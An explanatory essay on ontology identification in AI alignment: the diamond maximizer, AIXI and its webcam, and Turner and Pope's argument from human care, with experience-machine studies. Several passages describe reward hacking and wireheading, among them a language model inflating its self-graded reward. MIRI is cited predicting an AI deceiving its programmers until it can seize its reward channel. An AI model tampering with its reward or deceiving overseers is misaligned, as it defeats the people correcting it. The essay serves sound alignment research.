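# Human care for real objects as evidence that ontology identification can be solved

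## The problem of pointing a goal at things in the world

Ontology identification is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence pursue what its designers intend. An AI that learns about the world builds an internal picture of it, and nobody chooses the form of that picture in advance. But the designers usually want the AI's goal to concern something in the world itself, such as a patient's health or the amount of diamond in a warehouse. Someone therefore has to find the part of the picture that represents the patient or the diamond, and keep the goal attached to that part when the picture changes.

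De Blanc (2011) pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that when an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one, a goal written in the old terms may have no clear meaning in the new ones. De Blanc added that people go through such crises too, and proposed studying how they cope. Some alignment researchers have since argued that people already solve the problem whenever they love a child or a dog without knowing what it is made of.

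### Basic terms

A *world model* is the internal representation that a mind uses to predict and plan. In an example from *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), someone looks at a single photograph and understands that an action is harmless because there is water below, and that it would be catastrophic without the water. The viewer's world model supplies both outcomes, since the photograph shows neither. Capable AI systems probably need a world model too. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that an agent cannot learn to act well in general without also learning how its environment behaves.

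An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things that a mind's picture of the world is built from. A cook's picture of a cake contains flour, eggs and heat, while a chemist's picture of the same cake contains starch, proteins and energy. The word comes from philosophy, but in computing it usually means something that an engineer writes down. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) cites Gruber's 1993 definition, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". The ontology of a learned world model is far less explicit, which makes it hard to point a goal at things in the world.

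A *terminal value* is something valued for its own sake. A parent who works overtime to pay for a child's medicine values the wages as a means and the child's health as an end. *Reward* is the signal that strengthens or weakens whatever a learner has just thought or done, like the biscuit a dog gets for sitting. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems this way, the reward is a number.

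*Wireheading* means obtaining the reward signal or pleasant sensation directly, without the events that were meant to cause it. A pupil who breaks into the school's computer and changes their marks does something similar. The word goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats compulsively stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes and neglected natural rewards such as food.

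There is a simple argument for why a reward-seeking machine might do the same. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, suppose that each step pays between 0 and 1, that tampering with the signal is always possible and pays the full 1, and that honest work pays at most some smaller amount *r*. Tampering now then beats working now by at least 1 − *r*, however heavily the agent discounts the future, because no future can be worth more than one of endless tampering. They also tried it out on two small language models, letting each model grade its own answers and using the grade as the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence news summaries, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy both came to about 0.20. (Tampering here took no more effort than writing down a high number,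 so the experiment tells us little about a reward signal that is hard to reach.)

Agents can learn to wirehead even when another policy would yield more reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents could relieve an internal "need" by themselves, but the reward for doing so was provably bounded, and solving the assigned task was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, nonetheless produced agents that relieved the need and left the task unsolved. A modest penalty for resetting the need was enough to restore task-solving.

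*Pointing a goal at an object* means making a mind value the object itself rather than the sensations or signals that usually accompany it. A wireheading agent may pursue its goal very competently, but the goal points at the signal.

### The diamond maximizer and its two unknowns

Most things people want from AI are hard to define. If a machine told to promote happiness does something horrible, the fault may lie in the definition of happiness rather than in a failure to connect that definition to the world. Alignment researchers therefore imagine a *diamond maximizer*, an AI with the easily defined goal of making as much real diamond as possible. The entry *diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and scores a whole history of the universe by how long its carbon atoms spend in that state.

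The thought experiment also gives the designers unlimited computing power. In its "unreflective" version, the computer is separate from the universe it acts on, except for its inputs and outputs, and has no similar agents to deal with. These generous assumptions remove many other problems, about machines that reason about themselves or their rivals, and leave more or less only ontology identification.

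*Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, divides what remains into two unknowns. The *unknown substrate* is the possibility that nobody knows what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks might consist of something else. Physicists have worked with quantum fields for less than a century, so a goal that relies on today's list of fundamental things relies on one that has been stable for only a short time.

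The *unknown representation* problem is that the designers do not know how the agent's world model encodes diamonds. Some part of the model's numbers or program code may represent diamonds, but it is not labeled. Even a complete knowledge of physics and of diamonds would not tell the designers where to find it.

According to Arbital, unknown representation will probably cause trouble sooner than unknown substrate. An AI is likely to find a more efficient way to encode diamonds, and reorganise its world model accordingly, long before it makes a discovery in fundamental physics. A realistic AI would also model the world at several levels, reasoning about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It might then represent a diamond as a hard sparkly stone at one level and as a carbon lattice at another, and the goal would have to identify the right thing at both.

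### Why pictures of diamonds are easier to ask for

The standard illustration uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable way its surroundings might work, giving more weight to possibilities that are simpler and to those that fit what it has observed. It then takes the action that promises the most total reward, on average, across all those possibilities.

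Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent can collect more reward than AIXI on average across all those weighted possibilities. AIXI is in that sense as intelligent as an agent can be, but it would still be hard to make diamonds its goal.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs predictions of what its sensors will register. If one sensor is a webcam, the designers know what the predicted webcam data mean, because they chose the webcam. They can write a rule that scores those data for how much they look like diamonds, and AIXI will maximize the score. But they can't write a rule that scores the diamonds themselves, because they don't know how each program works inside. A program might predict the webcam data perfectly using an atom-by-atom model of the room, in a format nobody has seen before.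 In a more extreme example from Arbital, the program simulates an entire universe, in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out the webcam's next frame. To count real diamonds, the rule would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even that would work only if someone there had been keeping track of diamonds in the world outside the simulation.

So the designers ask for pictures of diamonds. AIXI can then achieve this goal very well without any real diamonds, by getting control of the webcam and putting such pictures in front of it.

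De Blanc noticed that a goal defined over sensory inputs keeps its meaning however often an agent revises its physics, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. But such a goal is about the inputs, while the designer wants it to be about things in the world. Giving AIXI a richer goal does not solve this problem. The original agent maximizes an external reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to a very wide class of other goals, but these still assign value to histories of actions and sensory inputs. A designer can use them to specify any pattern of inputs, but has no direct way to specify the objects those inputs represent.

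The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that punishing the machine for touching the webcam would only give it a reason to deceive and placate its programmers until it was strong enough to take over the channel anyway. That prediction is about a very capable agent whose goal is the signal itself. A system trained with rewards won't necessarily end up with that goal.

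The difficulty with pictures also arises in ordinary machine learning, not only for an agent that nobody can build. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a diamond sits in a vault, and a trained system predicts very accurately what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will really stay there or somebody will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to. The two cases may look identical on camera. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* notes that the system may well represent the tampering internally, since it needs to do so to predict the images. Extracting that information is another instance of the unknown representation problem.

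### Counting carbon atoms

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers what happens when a goal refers to something inside an AI's world model and the model then changes. In its example, the programmers know about atoms but not protons, and their AI builds a world model in which atoms are basic and have no parts. In Arbital's version, the model has an entry for each atom, which gives a number for its type (6 for carbon) and lists the atoms bonded to it. The programmers inspect the model and write the goal directly into the AI as a count of the type-6 entries bonded to exactly four other type-6 entries. At this stage the goal does what they want, because a higher count means more diamond.

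Then the AI learns from experiments that atoms have parts, and it builds a better world model based on protons, neutrons and electrons. This is an *ontological shift*, a change in the basic kinds of things a world model contains. The diamonds haven't changed, but the new model has no type-6 entries.

The diamond count may fall to zero whatever the AI does. A plan that fills a valley with diamond and a plan that burns every diamond on Earth would then both score zero, so the goal would give the AI no reason to prefer either.

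An agent that reasons with probabilities will rarely rule out the old picture completely, though. Suppose it leaves one chance in a million that atoms are indivisible. Plan A would produce a great deal of real diamond, but only 10 units if atoms are indivisible. Plan B would produce no real diamond, but 1,000 units if atoms are indivisible. (The numbers are invented; only their proportions matter.) The world of protons and neutrons adds zero to both plans' scores, because nothing in it fits the goal's definition of diamond. Plan A's expected score is therefore 10 × 0.000001, or 0.00001, and Plan B's is 1,000 × 0.000001, or 0.001. The AI chooses Plan B, which scores a hundred times higher, based entirely on a possibility it considers almost certainly false. More evidence for nuclear physics doesn't change the choice, because at one chance in a trillion both scores shrink by the same factor.

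Arbital gives a more extreme example, a variant of AIXI that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. The agent would settle on the simplest such universe that fits the results of quantum experiments. That universe contains a gigantic computer, made of these atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside the computer. It is not obvious what this would look like to someone nearby.

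The programmers hoped for *rebinding*, which means attaching the old value to its counterpart in the changed world model. The AI works out that what it used to call carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, and that the bonds between them are shared electrons, and it resumes its count. Sensible rebinding is often easy to recognise. De Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, and which then discovers that there are five. Clearly it should still stand at the right-hand end. It is hard to state a general rule that gives the obvious answer, and Arbital lists this as an open problem.

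Even a good rule would leave some cases undecided. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. The old goal doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because it dates from before anyone had heard of neutrons. The definition in *diamond maximizer* does include such a diamond, since it allows any number of neutrons, but its author already knew that neutrons exist. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of someone to care a lot about. Once people learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of them, the old category "person" doesn't decide the case, and whoever redraws it is making a judgement about values.

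Unsigned comments below the Arbital entry dispute that these stories identify the real difficulty. They argue that the trouble comes from writing the goal by hand into a particular ontology, which nobody would seriously try with anything more complicated than diamond. On this view, an AI that learned what a "programmer" is from experience could use the same ability to work out what a programmer is under a new physics, or its idea of a programmer would just adjust along with its other beliefs. According to the comments, the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently arrived at the same objection. The objection seems strong against the carbon-counting story, where the failure occurs because the programmers fixed the meaning of "carbon" too early. It is weaker against the vault story, because a system can have an accurate and up-to-date concept of a diamond and still have a goal that concerns only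 what the cameras show. The comments concede something close to this, that there is "some real problem about getting agents to actually care about stuff" in the world.

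## The argument from human care, premise by premise

The argument that people already solve this problem grew out of a dispute about one paragraph in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published in June 2022. The list argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, would probably kill everyone. The disputed paragraph, item 19, is about goals. Engineers train a machine-learning system by adjusting it until some number, such as a reward, improves. According to Yudkowsky, nobody knows how to use this kind of training to make anything inside the system point "at particular things within the environment". He says engineers can only aim at fairly shallow functions of the reward and of what the system senses. Trained systems would therefore have the same problem as AIXI with its webcam, because no known rule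 about the images guarantees that the world behind them is safe.

The item allows for exceptions. A system's goal might come to concern something in the outside world by accident. Humans "ended up pointing to their environments at least partially", though they also have many motives about their own inner states.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments and asked where the accident was. (Turner later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind and resigned over a military contract, as Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.) Had evolution stumbled on a way to make people care about the real world, or did each person stumble on it separately? Neither seemed likely to Turner, because people come to care about things outside their own heads so regularly. He concluded that the problem must be solvable, since the human genome solves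 it "millions of times every day". (Fewer than half a million children are born each day, but nothing much depends on the figure.)

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* also uses humans as evidence, but for the opposite conclusion. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies of themselves, yet it produced people who use contraception. In *AGI Ruin* this is the one known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence, and the resulting minds did not adopt the goal that the process had selected for. Turner's claim was about a single lifetime, in which genes build a brain, experience trains it, and the adult cares about certain things in the world. He did not claim that evolution had made people want what it selected for. He thought the single lifetime was the better comparison because nobody plans to rerun evolution to get an AI.

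### Three feats

Another commenter thought that Turner had changed the subject. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky probably didn't much mind whether an AI cared about the world or about its own experiences. His concern was whether anyone could direct it at a very specific task in the world. Turner answered by separating three things that a designer might manage to do.

The easiest is to produce a mind that terminally values something sensory, like the version of AIXI that wants its webcam to show diamonds.

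It is harder to produce a mind that reliably values something beyond its own sensory signals, even if the designers can't say in advance what that will be. The mind might care about dogs, diamonds, or trees whose trunks have a certain cross-section in their fifth year.

The hardest of the three feats is to choose a kind of thing beforehand and then produce a mind that cares about it. That advance choice distinguishes it from the previous feat. The commenter wondered whether the difference was that "dog" is a vague concept and "diamond" a precise one, but the precision of the concept doesn't affect which feat it is. Making a mind care about dogs on purpose counts as the hardest feat, and training a mind without knowing what it will value doesn't count, even if it turns out to love diamonds.

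Turner thought that alignment researchers had no reliable way to do even the middle one. A trained network might come to care about the world or about its inputs, but being unsure which will happen doesn't explain why either would.

For evidence that the hardest feat is possible, Turner pointed to children and dogs. A child who grows up with a dog will very probably come to value that dog for its own sake. (Turner's explanation of how this happens, which involves rewards and learned concepts, is a separate claim.)

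The example fits fairly well. Parents who bring home a puppy have chosen what their child will probably love, and they need no neuroscience to do it. If they had brought home a kitten, the child would probably have loved that. But the child's brain is already disposed to form such attachments, while an AI designer has to supply the disposition too. The child also loves one particular dog and needn't want there to be more dogs, whereas a diamond maximizer has to care about every diamond that exists or could exist.

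Turner didn't claim that the example shows how to build a maximizer. The commenter suggested that anyone who could reliably build a dog maximizer might have mostly solved alignment. Turner thought that dogs and diamonds would be about equally hard to maximize, and that the difficulty probably came more from having to maximize them than from their being in the real world. He thought it would be much easier to build a mind that cares how many real dogs there are, and picks plans that lead to a lot of them, than one that makes as many as possible.

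Diamonds are a worse example of human care than dogs. One critic knew of nobody who values diamonds as chemistry defines them, and blamed deceptive marketing for people wanting them at all. Someone who wants a diamond only to impress the neighbours values it as a means, so a convincing fake would do. There may well be people who care that their diamond is real even though nobody could ever tell, but they are much harder to find than children who love a dog.

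### The argument in five steps

In July 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, made the case at greater length. Turner did the writing and credited Pope with the habit behind it, which is to ask how humans manage any part of alignment that looks hard. The argument's steps are roughly as follows.

1. People value particular things outside their own minds, and value them for their own sake.
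2. They do this without knowing what those things are ultimately made of.
3. They do it reliably.
4. Some physical process, which begins with genes and continues through experience, brings it about.
5. Researchers can find out how that process works and use something like it in an AI.

Every later step depends on the first. An owner who pays for a dog's operation might be doing so only to relieve their own distress, and in that case humans would only be an example of the easiest feat. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about this.

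The second step seems the safest, because people loved dogs long before anybody had heard of cells or atoms. But Arbital describes a kind of human distress that resembles the diamond maximizer's trouble with nuclear physics. Some people learn that the universe consists of atoms and empty space, and wonder how love, free will or even people can exist. According to Arbital, human desires evolved to respond to the brain's ordinary way of representing other people. A description of the same people as arrangements of atoms doesn't trigger those desires, so the world it describes can seem to contain nothing worth caring about. Unlike the carbon-counting AI, people in this state usually go on looking after what they care about, such as their children and dogs.

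Not knowing what dogs are made of corresponds to the unknown substrate, and not knowing how a child's brain encodes a dog corresponds to the unknown representation. The child's parents never learn that encoding, yet the child comes to love the dog without anyone attaching a value to the right group of neurons. If that is how it works, human care suggests that a designer might not have to find diamonds in an unfamiliar world model, provided the learning process makes the connection by itself. It doesn't show how a designer could find them.

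The third step is harder to judge than the example of one child and one dog suggests. Some people dislike dogs, and people differ enormously in how much they care about strangers and even more in how much they care about animals. Turner and Pope's critics often took this variation as a reason to think we can learn little from humans. A vegan who joined the discussion argued instead that, since the aim is to build one mind rather than a whole population, researchers could study how some people came to care about creatures far weaker than themselves.

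That suggestion is reasonable, but it weakens the argument somewhat. If one person in twenty ends up with the desired value, the process that produced it is reliable only for someone who knows what made that person different.

The commenter who had questioned Turner in the comments on Yudkowsky's list asked for better examples of people reliably caring about something in the world that has no simple sensory counterpart. Sex is a weak example, because orgasm rewards it directly. The wish not to live in a simulation looked more promising, because it seems to be common and sensory rewards don't directly shape it.

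Nearly everyone who thinks that the mind depends on the brain will accept the fourth step, but Turner and Pope drew a lot from it. They imagined an alien visitor who reports having trained computers made of protein, some of which ended up with human values. They thought many alignment researchers should then drop their work and find out how the aliens had got so far. The protein computers represent people. Turner conceded that the aliens acted on purpose and evolution did not, but he thought this made no difference to the main point, that such computers exist. He was impatient with the reply that people care about others because natural selection favoured it, since that may explain why the mechanism exists but not how it works.

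The argument is most likely to fail at the fifth step, because the brain might be too tangled for anyone to extract anything useful from it. Turner and Pope thought the evidence for this was surprisingly weak, but they accepted that it could be true and that researchers might then do better to study simpler artificial agents. In that case, they wanted to return to the human example after each major advance in machine learning to see whether it made more sense.

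Even a mechanism that researchers understood might not carry over to machines. The discussion repeatedly used aeroplanes as an analogy. The principles that keep a bird in the air also work for aircraft that lift hundreds of tons, though no living bird can lift even one, and nobody had to re-evolve birds to build an aircraft. But it's not obvious how much the Wright brothers learned from birds. Wilbur Wright watched them and concluded that they roll to one side by changing the angle of their wing tips. He still had to invent a way to make an artificial wing do the same, which he worked out while idly twisting a long cardboard box in the bicycle shop.

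Turner later proposed a good test for arguments of this kind. An analogy supports a conclusion, he said, only if both cases share the causes that produce the result. An electrical circuit can stand in for a spring, for example, because similar equations govern the two. He was objecting to the argument that because humans are intelligent and sometimes deceitful, a sufficiently intelligent AI will be capable of deceit too. By the same standard, children and dogs are evidence about AI only to the extent that an AI would acquire its values in something like the way a child does. Turner thinks it would, because he takes both brains and artificial neural networks to start out more or less random and to learn by similar rules. The fifth step depends on whether he is right.

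### What would follow

People who accept some or all of these steps can still disagree about what the steps establish. There are at least four possible conclusions, each stronger than the one before.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| It is possible in principle for a mind to value external things. | One person who really does so, and a physical explanation |
| Some process achieves this reliably. | Evidence that it happens in most people, or in people whose circumstances can be specified |
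| Engineers can achieve it. | A mechanism that they can understand and rebuild |
| Engineers can achieve it in a very powerful AI. | A reason to think that the value would survive in a mind far more capable than a human one |

The first conclusion was never in dispute. The preamble to *AGI Ruin* says that nothing on the list is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky thinks that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple methods that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But there is no such textbook, and the first serious failure with a dangerous system might leave nobody to try again. Evolution, by contrast, had hundreds of millions of years and could fail any number of times.

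The commenter also told Turner that everyone already agreed that it was possible. To the commenter, the interesting question was whether the human case made the problem look more *tractable*, meaning easier to solve in practice, than researchers had thought. The commenter thought it did, at least slightly, though perhaps not by much. The commenter accepted Turner's summary of the objection, that minds can care about reality but nobody knows how to make one care about a chosen part of it. Turner didn't think that anyone had solved that problem either. They disagreed about how encouraging the human case was.

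Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that engineers can learn to point an AI's goals at real objects in time for it to matter, and that the facts about human care are 1.5 times as likely if engineers can do this as if they can't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by 1.5, giving 4.5 to 7, or about 39%. To get from 30% to 80%, the researcher would need evidence more than nine times as likely if engineers can do this as if they can't.

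The rise to 39% is justified only if the original 30% estimate was made without considering those facts. Alignment researchers have all met people who love their children or their dogs. A researcher who considered this when choosing 30% should stay there, because moving to 39% would count the same evidence twice.

The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate. Children love dogs whether or not engineers can copy the process that produces this love, so that fact alone gives a ratio close to 1. More detailed evidence might change the ratio. For example, finding that a simple learning rule accounts for most of what people care about, across very different upbringings, would be much less surprising if engineers can copy the process than if they can't.

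Turner and Pope's best reply to the worry about double counting is that researchers knew the facts but had never examined them. In their experience, most people who considered the human case said that human brains are a pile of hacks and stopped there. Turner admitted that as late as 2021 he too had regarded humans as hopelessly messy, with little to teach anyone about alignment. One reader compared their claim to announcing that nuclear forces contain untapped energy, which is true but doesn't help until someone finds a way to tap it. Another answered that people had at least tried very hard with nuclear energy, while hardly anyone had tried as hard to study human values for alignment. This is a good reason to do the research, but it isn't yet a reason to expect the research to succeed. A researcher at 30% could agree with all of it without raising that estimate.

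### The complaint about AIXI

Turner and Pope also objected to how others had approached the diamond problem. Arbital moves quickly from wanting a diamond-making AI to the question of how to modify AIXI, and suggests several lines of research. One is to restrict the agent's hypotheses to a human-readable language, so that "diamond" might appear in its world model as, say, category 803,844 in a list the designers know how to find. Another is to write a program that searches the model for anything with the structure of carbon, and to rerun it whenever the model changes. A third is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamonds as whatever caused them. Arbital notes a problem with this last idea, which is that a sufficiently advanced AI might suspect that a distant superintelligence is simulating it, in which case the superintelligence would be the most probable cause of the pictures.

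Turner and Pope called these attempts reasonable given their starting point, but they questioned why anyone who wants a mind that cares about diamonds should start with AIXI. There are some relevant arguments, such as that an agent with consistent numerical preferences is harder to exploit, but Turner and Pope thought these were far too weak to single out such specific ideas from everything else a researcher might try. There is certainly some explanation of how people come to value things, but nobody knows whether there is a neat way to make AIXI value diamonds. Turner and Pope also expected the first AGI to acquire its values in a way much closer to a human's than to anything that would work for AIXI.

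Not everyone who liked the proposal to study humans accepted this part. One critic agreed that whatever the brain does is worth investigating, but thought that ontology identification also turns up naturally as a part of other problems. A different researcher gave an example of that. They had once assumed that a sufficiently good model of human irrationality would let an AI work out what people really want. Then they noticed that the AI would have to solve ontology identification as well, and became much more sceptical of the whole approach. (A person's wants concern the world as that person pictures it, and the AI may picture it quite differently.)

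After further discussion, Turner added a note narrowing his complaint. He meant that Arbital's leap to studying ontology identification in AIXI, as written, had too little evidence behind it, not that there was no good reason to study it there. He still found the approach unattractive in some ways, for reasons he didn't give in the note. This narrower complaint is compatible with ontology identification being a real problem, so the dispute is about where to look for a solution.

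The unsigned comments below the Arbital entry had questioned the same leap earlier, without appealing to humans. The commenter thought diamonds had misled people because they are so easy to define. With a simple definition, it is tempting to write the goal into a model of the world by hand, whereas the serious proposals of the time defined the AI's behaviour in terms of its perceptions. When pressed, everyone at MIRI the commenter had spoken to fell back on a subtler justification for the research, which the commenter had never seen published.

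The comments offer a plausible account of how a child who learns at school that animals consist of cells can still care about the same dog. The child's existing concept of the dog now includes the new information, so no one has to tell the child which cells to love. As with the vault, though, an updated concept doesn't determine what a person values, which was Turner and Pope's question. A child who enjoyed only the sight of a wagging tail could learn the same biology and might be equally happy with a film of a dog.

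## Whether people value objects or their experiences of objects

A comment on Turner and Pope's post describes a choice that would distinguish such a child from one who loves the dog. An owner chooses between a kind button, which makes the dog happy but leaves the owner believing it is sad, and a cruel button, which makes the dog sad but leaves the owner believing it is happy. Somebody who wanted only pleasant beliefs about the dog would press the cruel button. Most owners would presumably press the kind one, even though it would leave them worrying about the dog for years.

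The commenter raised the case to question it. Perhaps the owner is only comparing two present estimates, how happy the dog will be and how happy the owner will later think it is, and cares more about the first. People always make decisions using the picture of the world they have at the time, so perhaps they value that picture rather than the dog. The commenter wasn't sure whether this differed from valuing the dog. Another reader thought it was the same, since anyone who cares about a dog needs some picture of the world to act on.

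### What a desire is about and what guides it

Suppose a dog owner picks the action with the highest expected score, E[U], where U is whatever the owner is scoring and the expectation E is based on the owner's present beliefs about what each action would lead to. One owner might score the dog's happiness, while another scores their own later belief about how happy the dog is.

| | Kind button | Cruel button |
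|---|---|---|
| Owner who scores the dog's happiness | 1 | 0 |
| Owner who scores their own later belief | 0 | 1 |

Both owners do the calculation in their heads, using their present beliefs. The commenter's point is about E, which works the same way in both owners, so we can't use it to infer which U either has. We can infer that from the buttons, because the two owners press different ones. AIXI's problem with the webcam also came from its U, which scored only the pictures.

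Mistakes also show the difference between valuing a dog's happiness and valuing one's estimate of it. Suppose an owner picks the option labeled as making the dog happy, but a prankster has swapped the labels and the choice makes the dog sad. When the owner chose, their estimate of the dog's future happiness was as high as it could be. If the owner valued that estimate, nothing has gone wrong, yet an owner who found out about the swap would be horrified.

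So a desire can be about a dog even though only beliefs guide it. (What makes a belief refer to this particular dog is a separate question.) *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* draws a similar distinction for parents. A device that stimulated the right parts of the brain could reproduce the satisfaction of seeing one's children do well, but parents want their children to be healthy and to succeed.

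A sceptic could reply that the owner refuses to press the cruel button only to avoid feeling guilty at that moment. People do avoid brief unpleasantness even when this leaves them much worse off later, as when they put off going to the dentist. But it is hard to see why anyone would feel guilty about a sad dog without caring whether the dog was sad. And even if pleasant and unpleasant feelings taught the owner to care about the dog, it doesn't follow that the owner cares only about the feelings.

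A more practical worry is that the buttons are imaginary, and owners may well act more selfishly with real ones than they expect. *What we say and what we do* reports an experiment in which participants could keep money by letting another person receive electric shocks. They kept more money when the shocks were real than when they were hypothetical.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick published a similar case in 1974, and researchers have since put versions of it to hundreds of people. In Nozick's case, neuropsychologists offer you a machine that can give you any experience you like. You would feel as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this as evidence that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

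Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. In PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter, and 13% said they would.

A refusal supports Turner and Pope's argument only if it comes from caring about something the machine can't supply, and often it seems to have another cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused ignored the terms of the offer, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% said, roughly, that it would be depressing to come out every two years, as users do in the 1974 version. That worry is about experience, so their refusals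 are hardly evidence that people value anything besides experience.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), Guido Löhr found that among people who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had misread or embellished the scenario, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across versions.

### What happens when people start inside

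The refusals might also come from *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) connects this bias with the finding that people value a gain only about half as much as they value avoiding an equal loss. It describes a study of electricity customers, some of whom had a reliable but expensive supply and others a cheaper but less reliable one. The researchers showed both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

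Accepting Nozick's offer means giving up the only life one knows, so people may refuse because they are attached to what is familiar, to what is real, or to both. The obvious way to separate these motives is to make the machine the familiar option.

For his 2010 paper *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy whether they would leave a simulated life. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to the door one Saturday, explains that your whole life has been a computer program because of a mix-up, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. The students were in groups of 24, and De Brigard told the groups different things about their real lives.

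| What the students heard about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

About 84% of people refuse to enter the machine, but only half would leave it to be a rich artist in Monaco, which is odd if people refuse to enter because they value reality. Those who stay wouldn't have to live with knowing that everything was fake, because the stranger in the passage quoted by *a response to experience machine* (2022) promises to erase their memory of the conversation. De Brigard concluded that people are mainly reluctant to abandon the life they have had so far, real or not. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the responses partly to status quo bias and partly to risk aversion.

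Status quo bias now favours the machine, though, as Rowland (2017) pointed out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. About half the students who heard nothing about their real lives still chose reality, without any promise that it would be more pleasant. Three of the 24 students in the prison group chose prison. Neither pleasure nor familiarity easily explains those three choices, but three students are not many, and with groups of this size even the 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

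In De Brigard's scenario, leaving the machine also meant losing everyone you knew. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that this made the comparison with Nozick's case unfair, and ran a similar test on a more varied sample in two countries. When the scenario stressed that life outside would be quite different, 71% of Smith's respondents chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students.

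People who choose to stay in the simulation for the sake of their family and friends are hard to count as evidence for either side. They may want only the feeling of having a family. Or they may love the particular people they have known all their lives, and keep loving them after learning that those people are made of software, which would be a fairly successful response to an ontological shift. We can't tell which from the experiments, because the scenarios don't make clear whether the simulated people have minds.

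### What reality is worth

Weijers tried to design a version that would favour neither side. In it, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and will forget having chosen. Weijers asked students which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

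About 45% chose reality for Boris, some 40 percentage points fewer than chose it in Nozick's case. *Experience Machine Experiments*, the slides for Weijers (2018), breaks down the difference. Rewriting the scenario to remove irrelevant worries accounted for 16 points, having people choose for a stranger accounted for 12, and Boris's divided past accounted for another 12. By these figures, status quo bias matters but doesn't explain most of the original refusals.

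Boris would also enjoy life far more in the machine, and a person can value contact with reality but still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them, or 90%, chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

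Rowland didn't let participants answer that both lives would be equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland responds that participants also had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose the real life said that it made no difference. People who didn't mind should also have split about evenly between the boxes, but the participants split 73 to 8. I find no better explanation for this in the published objections than that most participants preferred the real life.

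Rowland's participants may have preferred the real life only slightly. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call this the "freebie problem". When one option includes something extra with no downside, people tend to take it, even if they think the extra is probably worthless. Somebody who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters still has a reason to choose the real life, in case they are wrong. Rowland's result therefore shows that reality can decide the choice between otherwise equal lives, while the original Boris case suggests that for roughly half of people it can't outweigh a much more enjoyable life.

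Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, varied the method of delivery instead. In their study, 29% accepted the machine, but 53% accepted a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Such a pill changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive, so some people who refused the machine may have objected more to losing touch with the world than to having artificial feelings. Others may have refused it because a tank with electrodes is more alarming than a pill.

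### Caring about a family and doing what is best for oneself

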